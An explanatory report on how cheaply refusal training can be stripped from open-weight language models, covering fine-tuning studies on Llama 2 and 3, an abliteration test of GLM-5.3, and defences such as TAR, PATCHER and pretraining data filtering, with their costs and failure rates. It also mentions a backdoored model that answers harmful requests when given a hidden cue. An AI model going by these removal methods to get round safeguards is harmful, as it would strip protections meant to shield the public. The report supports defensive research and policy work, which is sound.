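Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a little fine-tuning can undo much of a model's refusal training. They trained the smallest Llama 2 chat model (7 billion weights) on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. They then gave it 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's rules prohibited, and had GPT-4 rate how harmful the answers were. Before fine-tuning, 0.3% of the answers got the worst rating. Training on 10 examples raised this to 50%, and training on 50 or 100 raised it to about 80%.

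Ten examples are too few to teach a model to write malware, commit fraud and do everything else in the 11 categories. The model must have learned most of this earlier, and the examples trained it to comply with harmful requests. The figures measure how often a model gave seriously harmful answers, so a model at 80% did not necessarily refuse the other 20% of requests.

The often-quoted price of less than $0.20 also comes from this study, but it was for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Fine-tuning on ten examples raised the share of its answers rated most harmful from 1.8% to 88.8%. OpenAI screened customers' training data at the time but flagged none of the 100 examples in the study's largest set.

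OpenAI could at least respond to the findings, which the researchers reported to it before publishing. A supplier that runs the fine-tuning can also add its own safety examples to the customer's data. When the researchers mixed 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones, the share of answers rated most harmful fell from 91.8% to 23%. That was still far higher than the original model's share, and nobody can impose this remedy on someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home.

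Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on each of three ordinary instruction datasets, the share of its answers rated most harmful rose from less than 1% to between 12% and 19%. The model may lose some of its safety training as it learns something else, or training it to be more helpful may make it less likely to refuse.

A holder who fine-tunes a model for an honest purpose can retest it afterwards, and has good reason to. A test is less reassuring when the model comes from a stranger, because a model can be trained to pass it. The researchers also produced a model that refused ordinary harmful requests nearly as often as the original did, but answered most of them when they contained a hidden cue.

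A larger model was no harder to change. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned a version with 70 billion weights, part of the most capable open-weight family when Meta released it. They used a single GPU, the kind of chip that trains and runs most AI models, and spent less than $200, including the cost of producing the training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the altered one refused 5 (0.6%).

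The altered model was about as capable as the original. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on a broad test of knowledge and from 0.82 to 0.83 on a test of everyday reasoning, but differences that small are probably noise.

Most of the remaining refusals were about copyright, which the training examples had not covered. Judging by the paper's totals, the altered model still refused about 12 of 103 copyright requests. The effect of the fine-tuning had therefore spread well beyond its examples, though not completely. The researchers did not release the altered model, their training data or their exact method.

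In a companion study, Gade and colleagues needed tens of GPU hours to remove the refusals from the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. By July 2024, Volkov had done the same to Meta's newer Llama 3, in 5 minutes and for less than $0.50 with the 8-billion-weight version, and in 45 minutes and for less than $2.50 with the 70-billion-weight version (*Badllama 3*, 2024). The altered models refused significantly fewer harmful requests and scored only slightly lower on exam-style tests. The change fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone could apply to their own copy of Llama 3.

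Volkov estimates that removing refusal training took hundreds of GPU hours in 2022 and credits better algorithms for the decrease since then. These were standard methods for fine-tuning any model with less compute, so the decrease was largely a by-product of work unrelated to refusals. A supplier has little reason to want that progress to stop, because its honest customers benefit from it too.

These studies are better evidence that refusal training can be removed than that the resulting answers are dangerous. Volkov points out that a model can comply with every request and still produce gibberish. Multiple-choice exams are also a poor measure of how much practical help a model would give a criminal. Lermen and colleagues thought the models of 2023 posed only limited risks of misuse and were more worried about later models.

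### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime.

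GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws and Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, by Z.ai's own figures. GLM-5.3 was well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% to Claude Mythos 5's 78%, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen.

On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper concluded that the model could build complete attacks on its own and that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards". In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

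Vonk, a Dutch blogger who usually argues for running models on one's own computer, reports that Anthropic used abliteration to reduce GLM-5.3's refusals, which took about 2,200 GPU hours, or roughly $4,400. Lermen and colleagues had fine-tuned their model instead. GLM-5.3 refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2% and 12% afterwards, and it did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that a team experienced in such work would need about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200.

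Both sums come to $2 per GPU hour, so they apparently exclude salaries. Somebody who had to hire specialists would pay considerably more, while a skilled hobbyist might count their own labour as free.

The edited model also complied in all 50 trials of a simulated attack. A model that refused 5% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of complying 50 times in a row, so this result is compatible with the few refusals that Anthropic found in its other test.

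The benefit of removing a model's refusal training depends on the model's capabilities. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public. The difference could easily be due to chance. One Anthropic researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

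Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it does not release its own weights and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk notes that the report ends by asking governments to test the model's successors. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) contrasts the caution of Anthropic's Dario Amodei with the view of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Huang also has a commercial interest, because Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on. The same article quotes Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who considers the clearest argument for open models to be that they prevent a concentration of power.

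CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, has partly checked the claims about ability. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. In CAISI's run of the browser test, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American model scored 100%, a much wider gap than Anthropic found. Vonk explains that CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete attacks.

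The removal figures come from Anthropic's own work, but they are plausible because Lermen and colleagues and Volkov had removed refusals from smaller models for much less, and other people put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release. A competent team can probably remove GLM-5.3's refusals for a few thousand dollars in computing. The exact percentages are less certain because they depend on which requests Anthropic chose.

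Anthropic's description of GLM-5.3 as "without meaningful safeguards" is accurate for a determined holder, but otherwise harsher than these figures support. A model that refuses over 90% of clearly harmful requests has some protection against a casual user, though it may refuse less often when the harm is less clear. CAISI (2026) found that the safeguards of the unaltered GLM-5.2, the previous version, allowed it to help develop attacks.

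The comparison with Claude is partly a comparison between hosted and downloadable models. Even if Z.ai had spent two months on hardening instead of two weeks, users might still have been able to remove the model's refusals, because no supplier has yet shown a reliable way to prevent this. Z.ai's most important decision was to release the weights of a model with these abilities.

### Why a larger model costs more to alter

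The table sets the costs side by side. The row for Qi and colleagues shows harmful answers, and the others show refusals.

| Date | Model and size | Cost of removal | Before and after | Effect on ability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, 7 billion weights | 10 to 100 training examples | Harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 50–80% | – | Qi and colleagues |
| 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, 13 billion | Tens of GPU hours | – | – | Gade and colleagues, cited by Volkov |
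| October 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion | Under $200 | Refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% | None found | Lermen and colleagues |
| July 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion | Under $0.50 | Significantly fewer refusals | Minimal loss | Volkov |
| July 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion | Under $2.50 | Significantly fewer refusals | Minimal loss | Volkov |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3, 141 files of weights | About $4,400, or an estimated $1,200 for a practised team | Refusals fell from over 90% to 2–12% | No drop on science questions | Anthropic, reported by Vonk |

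Size accounts for part of the increase. The cost of training a model is roughly

*k* × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of text and *k* is the price of the computing for each weight and each unit of text. Fine-tuning follows the same formula with a much smaller amount of text, *d*. With the same examples, a model ten times as large therefore costs about ten times as much to fine-tune. Volkov's times fit this well. The larger Llama 3 has 8.75 times as many weights as the smaller one, and it took 9 times as long.

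Dividing the cost of fine-tuning by the cost of training cancels *k* and *N* and leaves *d* / *D*, the ratio of the holder's text to the supplier's. If a holder uses a millionth as much text as the supplier did, removing the refusals costs about a millionth as much as training the model, whatever its size. A supplier therefore can't protect the refusals by building a bigger model, because that raises both costs by the same factor.

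Size does not fully explain how much compute was used on GLM-5.3. Scaling Volkov's 45 minutes up to a trillion weights, a round figure for a very large model, gives only about 11 GPU hours. Anthropic used 2,200, even though abliteration involves no training and Volkov expected it to take less compute than fine-tuning.

Trial and error probably explains much of the difference, since Anthropic thought that experience would cut the cost by almost three quarters. Each trial on a large model uses many GPUs, and the altered model then needs testing. The two figures may also measure different things. Volkov timed a single successful run, while Anthropic's total looks more like the cost of the whole effort.

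Either way, the sum is tiny compared with the cost of building such a model. Even if GLM-5.3 had cost only $10 million to train, far less than the hundreds of millions spent on the most expensive models, $4,400 would be 0.044% of that, so its refusal training is a removable control by a wide margin.

### The hardware to run it

Once someone has an altered model, the main remaining obstacle is hardware. A model needs memory roughly equal to its number of weights multiplied by the memory for each weight. Lermen and colleagues put the memory needed to fine-tune their 70-billion-weight model at 70 to 80 gigabytes, or at least 35 if they stored each weight less precisely. The graphics card in an ordinary home computer has less memory than that, but a single data-centre GPU has enough. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware.

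Running the model can soon cost more than altering it did. If GLM-5.3 needed eight rented GPUs at $2 an hour each, a day's use would cost $384, and the total rent would exceed Anthropic's $4,400 within 12 days. In the condition for removal, this expense lowers *b*, since a system that is expensive to use is worth less to its holder. It isn't part of *c*, because the intact model costs just as much to run. Everyone who runs a copy bears this expense, including those who got the altered version for free.

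The expense probably deters curious individuals more than organised criminals, who can treat a few hundred dollars a day as a business cost. But anyone who rents hardware, rather than owning it, deals with a company that could refuse them or notice what they are doing.

Smaller models reduce even this obstacle. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, turned a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's hosted prices.

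## Training models to resist tampering: TAR and its successors

Hardware costs offer less and less protection, so a supplier who still wants to release weights can try to raise *c*, the cost of removing the safeguard. The best-known attempt is a training method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) applied it to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, whose ordinary refusals Volkov had removed for less than $0.50.

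Unlike refusal training, the main version of TAR is meant to make a model unable to answer expert questions on a dangerous subject, even when it doesn't refuse. It is also meant to keep the model unable to answer them after a holder fine-tunes it on that subject.

### Rehearsing the attack during training

Fine-tuning changes a model in steps. At each step, the training program runs a few examples through the model and calculates the loss, a number that rises as the model does worse. It then shifts every weight slightly to lower the loss. TAR puts a whole fine-tuning run inside each step of the supplier's own training.

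The supplier first adds an ordinary safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal state when it processes text about the restricted subject. This safeguard is easy to undo on its own, so the supplier simulates an attack by a hostile holder, fine-tuning the model for 64 steps to recover the lost knowledge and measuring how much of the safeguard survives along the way. The training program uses these measurements to calculate which change to the weights would have preserved more of the safeguard. It applies that change to the weights from before the attack and discards the attacked weights. Tamirisa and colleagues ran this cycle 750 times with varied attacks.

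Those steps alone could produce a useless model, since nobody can recover dangerous knowledge from a file of random numbers. The objective therefore has a second term that preserves ordinary ability. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ; D_retain)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning run, and E for the average over different kinds of run. D_TR is a set of texts on the restricted subject. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low if the safeguard survived the attack. D_retain is a set of ordinary texts, and L_retain rises if the model gets worse at predicting them or if its internal state drifts from what it was before this stage of training. The two λs set how much each term counts. In the biosecurity version, λ_TR was 4 and λ_retain was 1.

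The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues tried an earlier method that aimed to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. The loss shot up in the first few steps of the attack and then fell again, so an attacker who kept going would have succeeded. They used entropy instead, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability across possible next tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model at maximum entropy gives each a chance of 1 in 100,000 and writes gibberish. TAR trains the model to stay close to that state on the restricted subject throughout the attack.

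An exact calculation would have to trace how a tiny change in each original weight affects all 64 later steps, which is impractical with 8 billion weights. TAR instead treats the simulated attack as a fixed shift and assumes that any change that would help the attacked weights would also help the original ones. This approximation gets worse as the attack gets longer.

### What the published tests found

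Tamirisa and colleagues tested the method with four-option multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores about 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work, but not the dangerous details themselves. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning in 26 ways for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects, usually for 500 steps.

| Restricted subject | Score without TAR | Score with TAR, before tampering | Average score with TAR, after tampering | Score on other subjects, without and with TAR |
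|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

Older safeguards did much worse, and even the best of them for biosecurity let the average score climb back to 61.3%. TAR was clearly an advance on these tests, but its biosecurity version scored 12.6 points lower on other subjects. Since guessing alone earns 25 points, the model lost about 30% of what it could do beyond guessing.

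The average of 35.2% also understates what a holder can achieve by trying several methods and using the best one. The score stayed at 30% or lower in 18 of the 26 biosecurity tests, but it reached 43% to 53% in four and 60% to 68% in another four, close to the undefended model's score.

A second version of TAR, meant to protect refusal training, achieved much less. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

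Honest holders could still fine-tune the protected model. Training on economics texts raised the biosecurity version's score in economics by 5 points and its score on the restricted questions by only 2. But when the safeguard withstood an attack, the attacked model also did badly on other subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this the attacker's problem, but acknowledge that an honest holder could accidentally ruin the model if the training data included restricted material.

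### Thousands of steps or hundreds

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) weakened their claim for TAR between versions of their paper. In the abstract of the first public version, they wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and in the body they specified up to 5,000. In the abstract of the published version, they claim resistance to only hundreds of steps.

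In between, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined the released biosecurity model in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The team included four of the researchers behind the 2023 study of Llama 2 and its ten harmful examples. They repeated three of the original fine-tuning tests with the original code, changing only the random order of the training examples, and ran each test five times. The first version had reported scores near 25% in two of these tests and about 45% in the third. In the reruns, the highest score in each test was above 60%. The reported scores fell within the range of the new ones, so they were genuine results that happened to favour the defence.

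If an attempt costs *m* and succeeds with probability *q*, a holder who retries until one works spends *m* / *q* on average. By Qi and colleagues' rough count, each of these runs took at most 9 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. A data-centre GPU that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish a run in under 40 minutes, which costs about $1.25 at $2 an hour. If one attempt in five worked, the holder would spend a little over $6 on average.

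The first released TAR model scored near chance on the restricted questions in their standard format but above 45% when the same questions were formatted as a chat. Fine-tuning on text unrelated to weapons also restored much of the lost score, which suggests that TAR had hidden the knowledge without removing it from the weights.

TAR also damaged the model's ordinary abilities more than the original tests had detected. The updated model scored 4.8% on school arithmetic problems and 21.1% on programming problems, compared with 74.4% and 54.7% for the Llama 3 model it came from. It often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. On one set of general harmful requests, unrelated to the restricted subject, its rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 4.3% to 18.8%. The training had apparently weakened some of the model's refusals while protecting the other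 safeguard.

Tamirisa and colleagues replied in an appendix to the published version. They traced the formatting weakness to a lot of restricted material in their set of ordinary texts, and it disappeared when they cleaned the data and retrained the model. They confirmed that resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the examples. A software library had overridden their random settings, so their tests had used only orders already used in training. After they fixed this, the resistance held for 500 steps across different orders in nearly all their tests.

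The two teams therefore agree more than their abstracts suggest. TAR usually resists tampering for 500 steps but is unreliable at 1,000, and the extra steps cost perhaps 60 cents in computing. The reply does not address the collapse in arithmetic, which would be reason enough for most suppliers not to use this version of TAR.

### Noise and self-destruction

Another family of defences works directly on the model's internal state. Representation noising, which Rosati and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model so that its internal state during a harmful request resembles random noise. A holder who fine-tunes the model should then have nothing useful to build on. In the best reported result, a small Llama 2 model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

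Qi and colleagues also repeated this experiment with the examples in random order. At two of the three training speeds they tried, the worst of five runs left the model almost as harmful as one with no special defence. They also found that about three quarters of the test questions had appeared in the data used to train and attack the model, which makes the original result hard to interpret.

Other researchers have tried to build models that lose their general ability when someone alters them for harm. In 2023, Peter Henderson, who later worked on the critique of TAR, and his colleagues proposed "self-destructing models" and tested the idea on a small model of an older type. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a version for chatbots called Self-Degraded Defense (SDD). TAR behaves partly like this, since when its safeguard held, the attacked models did badly on everything.

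Self-destruction resembles the limit on wrong codes in a nuclear weapon, but a thief who reaches that limit loses the only weapon he has. Someone who ruins a copy of a downloaded model can start again from the original file, having lost only computing time. Self-destruction can therefore protect a model only if nearly every tampering attempt triggers it.

### TamperBench

Developers of these defences had mostly chosen their own tests. Casper and colleagues noted that papers proposing such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defences last only several hundred when other people test them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to make results comparable by running the same tests on many models.

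Their main experiment covered 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 with an added defence. The researchers tampered with each model in nine ways. Two methods fine-tuned it on harmless data, to imitate an accident by an honest holder, and six fine-tuned it on harmful data. The ninth disturbed the model's internal state while it ran, without changing the weights. For each model and method, the researchers tried 40 variations to find the most damaging, about 7,500 attempts in total.

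An automatic grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers counted an attempt only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This excluded models that complied with everything but had lost much of their ability. Without this condition, the version of one Qwen model rated most harmful would have been one whose ability score had fallen from 59% to 18%, and its advice would probably have been of little use to a criminal.

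All 21 models failed, each with a worst harmfulness score above 0.74. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller set of trials, larger models were no safer, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.93.

The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three models of about 8 billion weights each. The table combines results from both experiments, and its harmfulness scores are for malicious tampering.

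| Defence | Harmfulness after tampering | Ability before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3, 8 billion weights, chat version) | Average 0.85, worst 0.88 | About 0.45 |
| TAR, as released by its developers | Worst 0.76 | About 0.18 |
| TAR, applied by Hossain and colleagues | Average 0.79 on one model, no benefit on two | – |
| CRL, as released by its developers | Average 0.85, worst 0.87 | About 0.45 |
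| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, applied by Hossain and colleagues | Average within 0.04 of no defence on two models | – |
| CTRL and T-Vaccine, applied by Hossain and colleagues | Average at least 0.70 on Llama models | 0.07 to 0.09 on Llama models |

TAR limited harmfulness best, but only by a small margin, and it cut the model's ability score by more than half. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. SDD, the self-disabling method, made almost no difference. CRL, which disrupts harmful internal states, did nothing against malicious tampering but reduced the average harm after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. That would help a school or company that wants its model's refusals to survive ordinary fine-tuning.

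The defences also did better against weaker attacks. When Hossain and colleagues tuned the Booster method against short fine-tuning on mostly harmless data, it cut the harmfulness of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or higher with every defence they tuned.

### TamperTest's combined score

TamperBench mainly tests refusals, where TAR had shown little benefit even in its developers' tests. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) measured biosecurity knowledge, which is closer to TAR's main purpose. They fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps, because a model that resists for 400 steps is harder to misuse than one that fails at step 50, even if both have failed by the end.

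At step *t*, their measure of safety, *S*(*t*), is the share of biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong. Capability, *C*(*t*), is its average score on three general tests. The combined score adds up the product over the whole run of *T* steps:

∫ *S*(*t*) × *C*(*t*) d*t*, from 0 to *T*

The published scores lie between 0 and 1, so they amount to the average product of safety and capability during the run. Because the two are multiplied, high safety cannot make up for lost capability, or the reverse. A safety of 0.7 and a capability of 0.5 give 0.35, while 0.95 and 0.15 give only 0.14.

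Microsoft's small Phi-3 model ranked first with 0.358, although it had no special defence. A version of Llama 3 trained against disturbances to its internal state scored 0.321, an undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316, and a version of Llama 3 that reroutes harmful internal states scored 0.297. TAR ranked last, with its score listed as 0.145 in the ranking and 0.161 in the discussion of the results.

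TAR's average safety was 0.917, meaning that its model got only about 8% of the questions right. The questions have four options, so a model that guessed would get a quarter right and have a safety of about 0.75. TAR's model did worse than guessing, probably because it had stopped giving usable answers. Its average capability of only 0.144 also suggests this.

The ranking deserves some caution. Each test had only 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, and the gap between 0.321 and 0.316 means very little. The undefended model used for comparison was also a slightly newer Llama than the defended ones. A more basic problem is that the score falls when a model loses ability under attack, so a model designed to disable itself could work perfectly and still rank low. That doesn't vindicate TAR, because the other studies found that its model had lost much of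 its ability before anyone attacked it.

### Simulating longer attacks

TAR simulates attacks of 64 steps during training, but a holder can easily run thousands. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026), by researchers mainly at Tsinghua University, describes PATCHER, a method for simulating longer attacks. The researchers argue mathematically that the training signal becomes less accurate as the gap widens between the number of steps simulated and the number the holder takes.

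Simulating hundreds of steps for every small correction to the model would be too slow. PATCHER therefore runs one attack of 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then uses the same δ for 1,000 steps of defensive training, which minimises

α × L(θ + δ; D_safe) + (1 − α) × L(θ; D_safe)

D_safe is a set of harmful requests with safe answers, and L is the loss on them. The first term trains the model to answer safely after the attack, the second trains it to answer safely before the attack, and α, usually 0.5, sets the balance between them. The cycle runs 15 times, with a new attack each time. Training took 2.25 GPU hours, compared with 1 for ordinary safety training and 2.5 for TAR.

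In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights for 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples. On a standard set of harmful requests, the PATCHER model then gave harmful answers 18.2% of the time, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training and 91.2% for a TAR model. In this setting, TAR was worse than no special defence. The PATCHER model still learned a useful skill, arithmetic, from the same data.

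PATCHER's advantage shrank as the attacker's dataset grew, and also when the attacker's harmful examples came from a different collection from the one the supplier had used for practice. The PATCHER model gave harmful answers 37.1% of the time with one such collection and 71.4% with another, hardly better than the 76.1% for ordinary safety training. Lengthening the rehearsed attack from 50 to 300 steps made the model much more resistant, but further increases added little, perhaps because real attacks increasingly depart from the rehearsed ones. These are the developers' own results, mostly on a very small model, and the early results for both TAR and representation noising also looked better than later ones.

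Defences built against fine-tuning can also fail against other kinds of alteration. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found this in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same for several models, including a self-disabling one.

### Resistance as a cost

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by counting the fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands before the dangerous ability returns, according to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. By the post's account, refusal training lasts a few steps and TAR lasts hundreds, and the largest improvement came from leaving dangerous text out of the training data, the approach used in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

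The number of training steps is only a rough measure of an attack, because steps differ in size. An attack with 1,000 steps of 64 examples each uses 64,000 examples, eight times as many as one with 2,000 steps of four examples each. Cost in money is a better common measure, provided that it includes failed attempts and skilled labour. A cost estimate also needs a date, because computing gets cheaper and, as the forum post points out, AI models can increasingly do the engineering work of getting round a safeguard.

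An assessment of a tamper-resistance defence should count any ability the model loses from the defence itself, which affects every honest user. It should also count any ability the altered copy loses through tampering, which makes that copy less useful to the attacker.

Qi and colleagues suggest burglar-resistant safes as an example. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or a larger set of tools, and a buyer can weigh it against the value of the contents and how long the police take to arrive. A comparable rating for TAR's biosecurity model might state that it usually withstands 500 steps of fine-tuning, at about 60 cents an attempt, but fails almost completely against 4 of the 26 methods tried and loses nearly all its ability to do school arithmetic.

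## Leaving dangerous knowledge out, or testing as if the safeguard were gone: Deep Ignorance and gpt-oss

TAR is meant to suppress knowledge that a model has already learned, but enough fine-tuning brings much of it back. A supplier can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can provide less dangerous information if its refusals are removed. Or the supplier can remove the refusals before release, measure what the model can then do, and publish the weights only if the result is tolerable. Both approaches address *b*, the holder's gain in the condition for removal. Filtering also raises *c*, because the holder would have to teach the model the missing knowledge.

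### How the filter worked

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text without documents related to biological threats. The computing contract for these runs came to $476,000, which few researchers outside companies can afford.

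The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from scientific papers on the subject. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged, so the filter kept them. A small AI model then classified each flagged document as one to keep or discard. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document.

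In one test, the search missed only about 2% of the relevant documents, but more than half of those it caught were harmless. A supplier therefore has to choose between losing useful science and leaving some dangerous text behind. Casper and colleagues also point out that a supplier may discover a poor filter only at the end of a long training run and have to pay for another.

Using both filtering stages throughout added 0.83% to the arithmetic operations that training required. It added 18% to the GPU time, presumably because filtering used the chips less efficiently. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU hours, compared with about 15,600 to train one model. But a supplier can spread that overhead over many models trained on the same filtered text.

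### What the filtered models knew

The researchers tested the models with four-option biology questions like those used to test TAR. Three other AI models could answer 405 of the 1,273 questions from the options alone, so the researchers left those questions out of the main multiple-choice test. In a second format, the researchers never showed the model the options side by side and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability. Guessing scores about 25% in both formats.

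| Training data | Options shown together | Answers judged separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Stricter filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Stricter filter, then both stages for the last part of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Unlike TAR, filtering reduced the models' general ability little or not at all. The two biology columns give different results for the filtered models. They did about as well as guessing when the answers were judged separately, but kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown together. The second result may reflect some knowledge of biology, or the models may have learned to pick the option that looked like a correct answer, a kind of shortcut the researchers suspect.

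### Ten thousand steps for about $50

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (roughly 230 million words, counting each paper twice). They report that the filtered models resisted up to that point, more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training. A later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), describes the same result less favourably, as the amount of fine-tuning that restores the lost performance, and puts the cost of one such run at about $50.

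The holder's 305 million tokens are 0.055% of the 550 billion the supplier used. If the same text were enough for a model a hundred times as large, undoing the filter would cost about $5,000 by the earlier formula for training costs. The control would still easily count as removable.

*Deep Ignorance* concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more, and argues that finding suitable text may be the real obstacle. The researchers used public questions and papers that had cost other people over $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. This argument is reasonable for a lone amateur but weaker for a group with one expert member, because only one person has to compile the text and the others can copy it as easily as they copy a model.

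Filtering has a clearer advantage for honest holders. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the filtered models learned nothing more about biological threats. Models protected only by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal state on dangerous subjects, quickly lost their protection.

The experiment was also narrow. The models handled only text, had no training as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. The researchers tested the models' knowledge only with multiple-choice questions. They tampered with the models for at most 10,000 steps, and an attacker who continued for longer or used a different method might do better.

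### Text that the user supplies

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when the fact appears in its prompt. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, asked with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. This is a serious gap in data filtering because many models can now search the web.

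Finding and understanding the right paper is part of what an expert does, which weakens the reply that a person who can find the paper can read it without a model. Casper and colleagues also think, by analogy with human experts, that a knowledgeable model probably searches better than an ignorant one, but they know of no direct test on large models.

Circuit breaking helped here because it stopped the models from using the abstracts. In several tests, combining it with filtering protected the models better than either method alone. None of the combinations withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

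The researchers also tried replacing the filtered-out material with false information about biological threats. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the real questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models more familiar with the vocabulary and so better at guessing.

### Why programming is harder to leave out

A precise fact about a rare virus may appear in only a few hundred documents. If there are 500 and the filter catches 98% of them, 10 remain, and the model may never learn the fact properly. If 50 million documents teach a skill, the same filter would still leave a million.

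Hacking is much closer to the second case. People who attack software and people who write or repair it all need to understand how programs handle memory, how computers communicate and what mistakes programmers make. A supplier could delete manuals written for criminals from the training data, but the model would still learn most of what it needs for hacking from ordinary code and documentation. Deleting those too would ruin the model for programming, which many customers want it for. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open problem.

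Some harmful behaviour, such as insulting someone or attempting a harmful request, needs hardly any special knowledge. Models trained on less toxic text have not consistently resisted tampering better than other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

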